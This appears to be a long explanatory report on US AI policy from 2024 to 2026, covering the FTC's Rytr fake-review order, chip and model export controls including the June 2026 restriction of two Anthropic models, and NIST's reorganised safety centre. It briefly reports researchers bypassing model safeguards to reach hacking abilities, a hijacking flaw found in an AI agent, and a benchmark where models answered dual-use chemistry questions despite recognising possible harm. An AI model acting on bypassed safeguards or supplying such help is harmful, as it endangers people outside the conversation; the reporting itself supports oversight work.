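The FTC's complaint was weak, but it is hard to believe that Rytr's heaviest users were using it innocently. One subscriber interested in replica handbags and watches generated more than 1,200 reviews a day. Even if many were alternative versions of the same review, nobody could have carefully corrected them all. A complaint about what Rytr should have known from its records of those accounts might have met Ferguson's test.

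Outside opinion was also split. SIIA, the software industry's trade association, endorsed Ferguson's reading of the law in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024). Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, supported the FTC in its *TINA Comment to FTC re Rytr proposed order* (2024), arguing that fake reviews make markets less efficient and that dishonest practices thrive when enforcement is weak.

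In December 2024 the FTC voted three to two for a final consent order, a binding settlement that barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews. The ban was to last 20 years, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Rytr had already withdrawn the tool by the time of the complaint.

### Two reasons for setting the order aside

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, cancelled the Rytr order by two votes to none. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* begins with Trump's efforts to help the country "win the race to achieve global dominance" in AI, then gives two grounds for the decision: the original complaint had not described a violation of Section 5, and the Rytr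 order unduly burdened innovation.

The legal ground alone would almost certainly have been enough to set aside the order against Rytr. The FTC may set aside an order whenever it believes the public interest requires it, and it has broad discretion in deciding what that interest is. The commissioners wrote that they could not "conceive of any need to continue an order" that was not based on a violation. Rytr was not going to challenge the cancellation, because it had agreed to it.

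The second ground added little to the first. The commissioners reasoned that the order was an undue burden because Rytr had broken no law. That reasoning would make any order without a violation unduly burdensome, and it doesn't establish how much burden is too much when a company has broken the law. They also did not estimate the burden, which for Rytr was a ban on one product it no longer sold. The order may have affected other developers more, since Holyoak had warned that companies watch settlements and change their behaviour for fear of being next.

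Ferguson raised his legal objections ten months before the Action Plan, so they did not originate with the White House. In his dissent, he also made a competitiveness argument, attributing America's commercial power partly to its tolerance of new industries, but he did not mention a race or China. The White House introduced the race framing and requested the review that led the FTC to reopen a year-old settlement. The new majority might have reopened it anyway, but it had not done so before that request.

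Rytr may be a small case of displacement. The FTC had treated the tool as a deceptive product and later lifted its ban, citing AI leadership as part of the justification. But Ferguson had never accepted that the ban was lawful, and the change in the FTC's majority explains most of the reversal.

Businesses that publish fake reviews can still face penalties. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) notes that the FTC also sent companies a letter about its 2024 rule against fake reviews. The law firm sees the focus shifting from the tools that can produce fake reviews to the people who publish them. This gives developers more freedom but makes the FTC's work harder, because it has to find many separate publishers instead of stopping one supplier.

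### What else did the FTC review?

The cancellation was the FTC's first action to implement the Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy. The FTC did not name any other order under review when it announced the cancellation. The Plan also called for a review of investigations opened under Biden. One of these, a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that covered its AI business, continued under Ferguson in 2025.

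The commissioners also made clear that they still wanted cases against companies that deceive customers about their own AI. In the Rytr order they cited the settlement with DoNotPay, which the FTC had accused of misleading customers about what its AI service could do. Ferguson had supported that case on the same day as the Rytr dissent. A company that lies about its own AI makes the false statement itself, so the case doesn't depend on what its customers do later.

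### A policy statement against state AI laws

Trump's executive order of December 2025 also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC published a proposed statement on 1 July 2026, more than three months late (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*), and took public comments until the end of that month.

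Under its proposed policy statement, the FTC would act against AI companies that steer their systems toward undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect (Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026)). If a state law forces a company to do this, the company cannot obey both the state and the FTC, and federal law prevails. The FTC gave Colorado's AI law as its example, claiming that it "appears to coerce companies" into advancing the state's ideological aims.

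The Colorado provision concerned discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and healthcare, and Stateline reported that the state's legislature had already repealed it. The statement would be only guidance even if the law it addressed were still in force. A court might also find no conflict if a company could comply with the state law and tell its users how it had adjusted the model.

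Trump ordered the statement because he wanted the US to lead in AI, but the FTC's legal theory is about deceived consumers. That theory is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's dissent in *Rytr*, where he insisted that Congress had not given the FTC "the power to regulate AI" and that the agency should not distort the law to do so. A defender could answer that hiding how a model is steered is ordinary deception. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

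The FTC's proposed policy would allow some safety measures. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* explains that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks would raise no issue, and that a wrong answer caused by a real technical limit would not by itself be a violation. A developer that makes its model refuse dangerous but legal requests would face less legal risk if it told users about the refusals.

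The FTC has not become lenient towards AI companies in general. In October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* described the FTC's position that companies are responsible under consumer protection law for what their AI agents do, and contrasted it with Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case two years earlier. The two positions are compatible because Rytr's customers chose what to publish, while a company that uses an agent to deal with consumers is acting on its own behalf.

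## Why has AI leadership both loosened and tightened US export controls?

The FTC had to fit arguments about the AI race into a statute about unfair and deceptive business practices. BIS, the export control office, can cite leadership more easily because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 names American leadership as a goal. But Congress did not say whether a country keeps its lead by selling its best technology or by withholding it. In January 2025, officials cited leadership to limit chip sales to most of the world. Four months later, their successors cited it to drop those limits, and in January 2026 to let China apply for much better chips. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used the same act to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

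### How BIS controls an export

BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology. An exporter looks up the item, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use, any of which can make a licence necessary. Exceptions let some sales go ahead without one. For the rest, BIS announces in advance whether it will presume approval, presume denial, or judge applications case by case. It can therefore open or close a market by changing its review policy, without amending the list.

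US export controls cover more than goods shipped from the United States. Moving an American chip from Singapore to China is a re-export, and showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California is a "deemed export" to that engineer's country.

BIS can also restrict a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence for certain exports because officials have identified a risk. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish it. Since export decisions are also largely exempt from judicial review, the company has more reason to negotiate than to sue.

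### Two ways to stay ahead

Supporters of tighter controls argue that every chip kept out of China helps American laboratories stay ahead, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips and China struggles to make enough good ones. Others want looser controls so that foreign companies build on American chips and models. They argue that these sales pay for American research and that foreign programmers learn to write software for Nvidia's products instead of Huawei's, whereas a ban gives Huawei customers it might not have won by itself.

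The two camps disagree mainly about what a customer does when it is refused US chips. Refusing the sale works if the customer has to make do with less computing power, but if it buys from Huawei instead, the United States has lost a sale and helped a competitor. Neither camp's argument is about safety itself, though either approach can improve it. Refusing sales may keep dangerous capabilities from hostile governments, and a seller can demand security measures as a condition of the sale.

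### What the Diffusion Rule would have done

The Biden administration tried to both loosen and tighten export controls in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails" and promised to stop countries such as China from training advanced systems on American chips.

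The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which AGORA archives, required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere, with exceptions by country. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy them almost freely. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under US arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including Poland and India, were in a middle tier with quotas.

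BIS set the quotas in "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI at the time, has a TPP of about 15,800, so a quota of 790 million TPP equals roughly 50,000 H100s. Buyers in the middle tier had four main ways to get chips.

| Route | Who shared the limit | Limit, in H100 equivalents |
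|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | One buyer, per year | About 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | All other buyers in one country, 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington |
| National validated end user | One approved company in one country | About 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Universal validated end user | One approved company from the United States or an ally | 7% of the company's chips in any one country, 25% in all of them together |

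An American company with universal status also had to keep at least half of its chips in the United States. If it owned a million, at least 500,000 had to stay in the United States and another 250,000 there or in allied countries. It could place the remaining 250,000 elsewhere, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as India. The arrangement let American cloud companies expand abroad while keeping most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries.

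The rule also introduced the first export control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who obtains them can run a copy of the model without its developer. The control initially covered weights from training runs of at least 10^26 operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. BIS exempted published weights and those of any closed model less capable than the best published one, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved.

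Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could still store controlled weights in most countries if they met certain security conditions. The conditions for approved data centres were specific:

- An accredited outside assessor had to check compliance each year with federal standards for highly sensitive data.
- Server areas could have no windows, and each site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
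- Weights had to sit on devices that held no other organization's data. If an interface could leak a full copy within six months, the operator had to narrow and review it.
- Operators had to vet staff, report their chips twice a year and remove certain Chinese equipment from their supply chains.

These measures dealt more with theft than with misuse by customers. The rule did not prohibit remote access to models, so a foreign customer could still query one over the internet. It also exempted open models. BIS could hardly recall weights that anyone could download, but the exemption meant that someone seeking help with a biological weapon could use whatever an open model offered.

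Safety was nevertheless one of the official reasons. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and support powerful cyberattacks. A senior White House official spoke more directly about the rivalry, telling reporters that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones and that "every minute counts" (Defense One, 2025). Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach" that would stifle innovation.

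### Withdrawn two days early

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. It justified the delay with the leadership clause in the 2018 act, reasoning that a fast-moving industry central to innovation needed time to prepare and comment. The delay also gave the next administration time to drop the rule before companies had to comply.

On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. According to its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to formally repeal it and later replace it.

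The diplomatic complaint had some merit, since Poland, a NATO ally, would have faced limits that Sweden would not. But the announcement did not mention the risk of weapons or cyberattacks that BIS had described four months earlier, or explain what would now protect model weights from theft. Officials could have put Poland in the top tier and kept the guards and the audits. This is a fairly clear case of displacement because BIS cited innovation as a reason for dropping a safeguard, though the safeguard had never taken effect.

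BIS tightened other controls on the same day. It warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips carried legal risks, and published guidance on the use of American chips to train Chinese models and on diversion through third countries. BIS said all of this would maintain America's "global AI dominance".

The formal repeal took much longer. In January 2026, BIS amended a paragraph on licence policy that came from the Diffusion Rule, which suggests that the old text was still in the regulations. At the end of June 2026, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement. In the meantime, officials decided some large sales case by case, including those to G42 and Humain. Governments that wanted more chips now had to negotiate for them instead of relying on a published quota.

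### Chips for China

The administration's policy on China also changed direction. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay under the limits BIS set in 2023. In April 2025 the government told the company it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges. A month earlier, Anthropic had asked the White House to ban H20 sales.

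In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology, but would not sell them its best, second-best or third-best chip. He also tied the sales to a trade deal over rare earth magnets, so leadership was not the only reason for them. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

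In April, officials treated the H20 as a chip that could help China catch up, but by July they treated the same chip as one that could keep China dependent. Both are competitiveness arguments, and BIS had no reason in the statute to prefer one.

Lutnick's reassurance about third-best chips held only until 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance, and the Nvidia chips that surpassed it were mainly the newer Blackwell models.

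BIS carried out the decision in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An exporter has to show, among other things, that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders;
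- making the chips will not take factory capacity from equal or better chips for American users;
- total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers;
- the buyer screens its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory has confirmed the chips' performance.

The 50% limit may be generous. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. Under ordinary licences, the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland a tenth of that number over three years, although Polish companies could have obtained more by becoming validated end users.

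The looser policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the country first. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government simultaneously raised import tariffs on chips of the same performance. Routing the chips through the United States therefore lets the government collect its share through the tariff, without charging for an export licence.

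BIS called the change "necessary to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Kessler said in the announcement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". BIS wrote that the conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing does not exceed American capability or supply. Under this relative standard, China may gain computing power as long as the United States has more. That makes sense in a race, but it is a poor measure of safety, because a Chinese model that helps someone build a weapon is no less dangerous when an American laboratory has a better one. The existing bans on military end uses still apply, but the conditions don't limit how capable a model the buyer may train.

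Loosening controls also only increases sales if China is willing to buy. By the day BIS announced the rule, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, was saying that China was rejecting the H200 and had outfoxed the American strategy, according to a note in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). If Beijing prefers to protect Huawei's market, offering American chips will not create the dependence that Lutnick wanted. The offer would then achieve little under the second theory of leadership, though it would also do less harm under the first.

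### An order that rules out licensing

By spring 2026 the White House was worried about what the newest American models could do to computer networks. Trump was due to sign an order on the subject on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Trump said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

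He signed a revised version in private on 2 June. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, compared it with a leaked draft and found only one major difference: the government would have 30 days to examine a model before release instead of 90. So the order kept the review, though concern for the American lead may have shortened it by two months. The post's author, who opposed the order, called it a fairly major win for the administration's safety camp.

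The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the agencies would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for its developer to work with the government. The order authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this clause the most important one, and points out that a mandatory system would need just such a benchmark for dangerous capabilities.

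### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

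Public reports cited by Mayer Brown trace the letter to a warning from another American company. Researchers had apparently bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to their full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

Lutnick's legal grounds were a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule covering exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a Reuters report, presents that risk as the reason for the action. But Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).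 The two accounts are compatible, since Lutnick named the risk that the rule requires him to find but apparently did not set out the evidence for it.

The Commerce Department eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed named "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on release protocols. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of organizations whose names it had shared with officials. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and the company restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. DW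 reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them.

### Was it safety or rivalry?

The reported trigger was a safety problem, a product whose safeguards had failed and which could help someone commit serious crimes. But export law let Lutnick respond only by restricting foreigners' access. The letter required foreigners, but not Americans, to have a licence to use Fable 5, so it did not restrict American criminals. The letter protected the public against domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not apply it as written and shut down both models entirely.

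The rivalry with China was therefore both part of the legal basis for the control and the main objection to it. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk intelligence firm RANE, warned that limits on frontier models could slow American innovation and give Chinese developers an advantage in selling competing models. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) raised American competitiveness among its concerns. Yet officials who had refused for more than a year to let regulation slow the industry took a leading American model off the market, which the Biden administration had never done.

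Some critics suspected that officials were instead acting on a grudge against Anthropic. One, in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials, and pointed to their long feud with the company over its limits on military use of Claude. That history makes the suspicion reasonable. But two weeks later officials asked OpenAI, with which they had no such feud, to restrict its next model. This fits a general worry about hacking better than a grudge, although the request to OpenAI was milder than the order to Anthropic, which threatened penalties.

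The legal basis was weak in places. The Harvard Law Review blog notes that Commerce might have relied on a control-list entry for the models, but the Diffusion Rule was to supply the entry for model weights, and the administration had rescinded that rule. Commerce therefore treated the models as controlled technology and remote use of them as an export. But BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or code. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

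The software company Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It argued partly that the government had exceeded its statutory powers, a kind of claim that the exemption from the APA still allows. But Commerce lifted the restrictions about two weeks after imposing them, so a court may never rule on that claim.

The administration defended its procedure as well as its purpose. In July, Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler may be right about the law, and speed matters if a model is helping attackers. But a quick review would have let the agencies that employ the government's cybersecurity experts judge how serious the flaw was.

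### Has the United States begun to license AI models?

Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, describing the framework as voluntary "in name only". The administration's opponents are not alone in this criticism. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already argued that the order was creating an involuntary preapproval regime, and cited the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI as confirmation.

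Although the review is voluntary, a company that has seen Commerce shut down a competitor's product by letter would be unwise to release a powerful model without asking the government first. By mid-July, officials were also deciding which organizations could use the newest models, according to two people quoted in a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves.

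A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases by private companies. Trump's June order, which disclaims licensing, supports this, as does OpenAI's description of the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as short-term. Officials can also point out that the only formal order known from that summer lasted 18 days. But the disclaimer limits only what the June order authorizes. It does not affect the export control act, under which Commerce had required an actual licence.

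The word "licensing" describes exactly what happened to Anthropic in June, but it fits other developers' experience less well. A true licensing system has published criteria, deadlines, and a way to appeal. Developers have instead been getting case-by-case requests and approvals, which take away some of the same freedom without providing rules for how to qualify. A public licensing law might be stricter on paper and still be easier to plan for.

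How far the comparison holds depends on documents the government has not released. It reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The benchmark is classified. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not disclosed the June letter either, and the public knows its contents largely because reporters obtained copies. When the restrictions ended, it was unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed the flaw that started the episode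 or mainly promised to cooperate.

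## What happened to safety work at the US standards agency?

The Commerce Department, whose letter led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, also runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST cannot order a company to do anything. Under Biden, its AI Safety Institute tested new models for dangerous abilities. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a list of tasks with no mention of safety. CAISI still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Its tasks no longer include standards for identifying AI-generated content, but now include comparing American models with foreign ones.

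### Voluntary documents with legal effects

NIST calibrates instruments, publishes reference data and writes voluntary guidance for companies. Others often make that guidance binding. A hospital, for example, can make following a NIST document a term of its contract with a software supplier. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, can protect a company that substantially follows the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI, so when NIST edits the profile, it changes what counts as a defence in Texas.

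The agency's main document on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023. Congress asked for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, as the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) recounts. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes 18 months of open drafting with more than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government.

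The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants software that looks for tumours in X-rays. It would first make someone responsible for the system (govern) and work out which patients a mistake could hurt (map). It would then test how often the software misses a tumour and whether it misses more in women than in men (measure), and decide whether to use, limit or withdraw it (manage). NIST set no maximum error rate, so the hospital decides how much risk to accept.

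NIST also defined what makes an AI system trustworthy. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists the qualities, including safety, security, reliability, transparency, privacy and fairness. NIST wanted developers to weigh safety against the other qualities well before it had an AI Safety Institute.

### How trust is supposed to help a country lead

Biden's officials made a competitiveness argument for safeguards. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, argued in November 2024 that safety produces trust, trust speeds up adoption, and adoption leads to more innovation. On this view, a country that tests its AI well should end up ahead of one that doesn't.

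The argument makes sense where buyers can't judge quality. A hospital can't easily tell a good tumour detector from a bad one, so it may buy neither. A credible test would let the better supplier show that its detector is better, and the hospital would buy sooner. This only works if products can fail the test and buyers learn which ones failed.

The argument from trust also works only for harms that buyers care about. A hospital loses money and reputation if software misses tumours, so it will pay for accuracy. But a company that buys a chatbot to answer customers' emails gains little from knowing that the model refuses to help make nerve agents, because the victims of an attack would be other people. Trust is therefore a weak argument for preventing severe misuse, which needs a different justification, such as national security.

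Trump's officials and their partners still make the trust argument. In 2026 NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Its stated aims include building public trust in agents and promoting both "trusted adoption" across the economy and US leadership in international standards bodies. The head of MITRE, a non-profit research organization that runs AI centres with NIST, promised "reliable, secure, and trustworthy AI to ensure America's technological and marketplace dominance". Raimondo could have agreed with most of that statement, but probably not with the goal of dominance.

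### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

The first documented change came in early March 2025, before the AI Safety Institute was renamed. NIST sent a revised research agreement to members of the institute's consortium, which included companies, universities and other organizations. Wired reported that the new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. NIST had also removed references to tracing where content came from and labelling synthetic content. It now asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

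Most of that last phrase comes from Trump's January 2025 order, and the wording appeared in instructions for researchers about six weeks later. NIST did not have to explain the change because the agreement was not a rule.

Lutnick announced the new centre on 3 June. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which standards he meant, since the institute never had the power to limit anyone. The table compares the institute's founding announcement of November 2023 and its strategy of May 2024 with the tasks Lutnick set for the new centre.

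| Area | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Help industry with testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI |
| Guidance | Standards for safety, security and testing | Guidelines on security, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No task |
| Severe misuse | Tests of new models, by agreement with developers | The same, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons |
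| Foreign models | No separate task | Compare them with American ones, track their adoption, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensure US dominance of standards |

Testing for severe misuse and the voluntary agreements with developers survived almost intact. The clearest loss is the work on fake content. Competitiveness was one official reason for the change, alongside Lutnick's complaint about censorship, so the competitiveness argument was at least partly responsible for displacing safety work.

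The phrase "demonstrable risks" could also narrow the work. Testers can already show whether a model writes working attack code, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model might escape its developer's control, so a cautious official could leave that risk out. But Lutnick introduced his three examples with "such as", so they don't exclude others. In the AI Action Plan, published seven weeks later, the White House also gave CAISI a part in a research programme on AI control (ways to keep AI systems under human control).

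CAISI's task of opposing foreign regulation fits badly with a measurement agency. If its scientists found that a European safety rule prevented accidents, they would have to report it, even though it weakened the position their centre was supposed to defend.

The other names changed later. NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), the group now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, and its work includes promoting AI technology developed in the United States. One of its six task groups still deals with testing and evaluation, and another with labelling data about AI risks. The international network of safety institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name, as the British institute had done.

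On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This time only the name changed, since the tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

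### The revision of the framework

In the Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework. More than a year later, in August 2026, NIST had not published a revised version. Its website still carried the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) under a notice that a revision was in progress. The official text was therefore unchanged, and companies could still use it.

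Under "govern" in the 2023 framework, NIST recommended diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the teams that deal with AI risk, on the theory that people with different backgrounds notice different problems. Under "measure", it recommended assessing the environmental impact of training a model. Misinformation is more prominent in the 2024 generative AI profile, which the White House did not name, so a revision limited to the framework might remove little about it.

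Only some of this is about safety as agencies usually weigh it. The make-up of a hospital's risk team is an employment and management matter, although it may affect safety indirectly. False statements from a chatbot are a more direct risk to its users. Fairness is the least certain case, because the White House did not list it but an editor might treat it as part of diversity. If NIST removed the advice to compare results across groups, a hospital following the framework might never learn that its software missed more tumours in women.

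The competitiveness argument also had little to do with this instruction. In AGORA's copy of the Plan, the instruction appears under a heading about free speech and American values, and the stated reason is that government policy should not interfere with free expression. A president with no interest in China could have ordered the same deletions. The deletions would weaken a safety consideration in places, but they are poor evidence that the AI race was the cause.

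Meanwhile, NIST has been adding to the framework. Its *Super intelligence* page, last changed on 30 September 2026, lists a concept note for a new profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The page still uses the framework's old name.

### Testing American models

The AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to new models before release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published reports on both. The work with the two companies continued after the institute was renamed CAISI. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of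 the computer it was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

That is ordinary safety work, and it helped the public without any appeal to a race. But it depends on the consent of the company, which can stop cooperating or decline to publish an embarrassing result. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, complained in September 2026 that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from testers they choose (Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*). CAISI also tests models, so "entirely" is too strong, but outsiders can't rely on results they haven't seen.

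The agreements also look less voluntary than they did. The Department of Commerce said in its original statement that it expected CAISI to work regularly with BIS. After what happened to Anthropic, a company may fear export restrictions if it shows CAISI that a model has a dangerous ability. This may make developers more willing to cooperate, or more careful about what they reveal.

CAISI has also kept building tests for severe risks. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same procedure can produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

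Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about 50% of the dual-use questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that could serve a harmful purpose. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. These refusal results measure safety, regardless of which country made the model.

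The next step is measuring "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do. If 20% of novices could complete a laboratory task without a model and 50% could with one, the uplift would be 30 percentage points. Uplift is closer to the danger that matters than a model's accuracy on chemistry questions, because even a correct answer may only repeat a textbook. On 24 November 2026 the centre asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to uplift studies (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

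NIST has also returned to failures that can happen without a malicious user. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the resulting report, which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions". In October the centre, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published practices for preparing for such incidents. NIST traces the workshop report to the Action Plan, so safety work came out of a plan titled "Winning the Race".

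### What the tests of Chinese models measure

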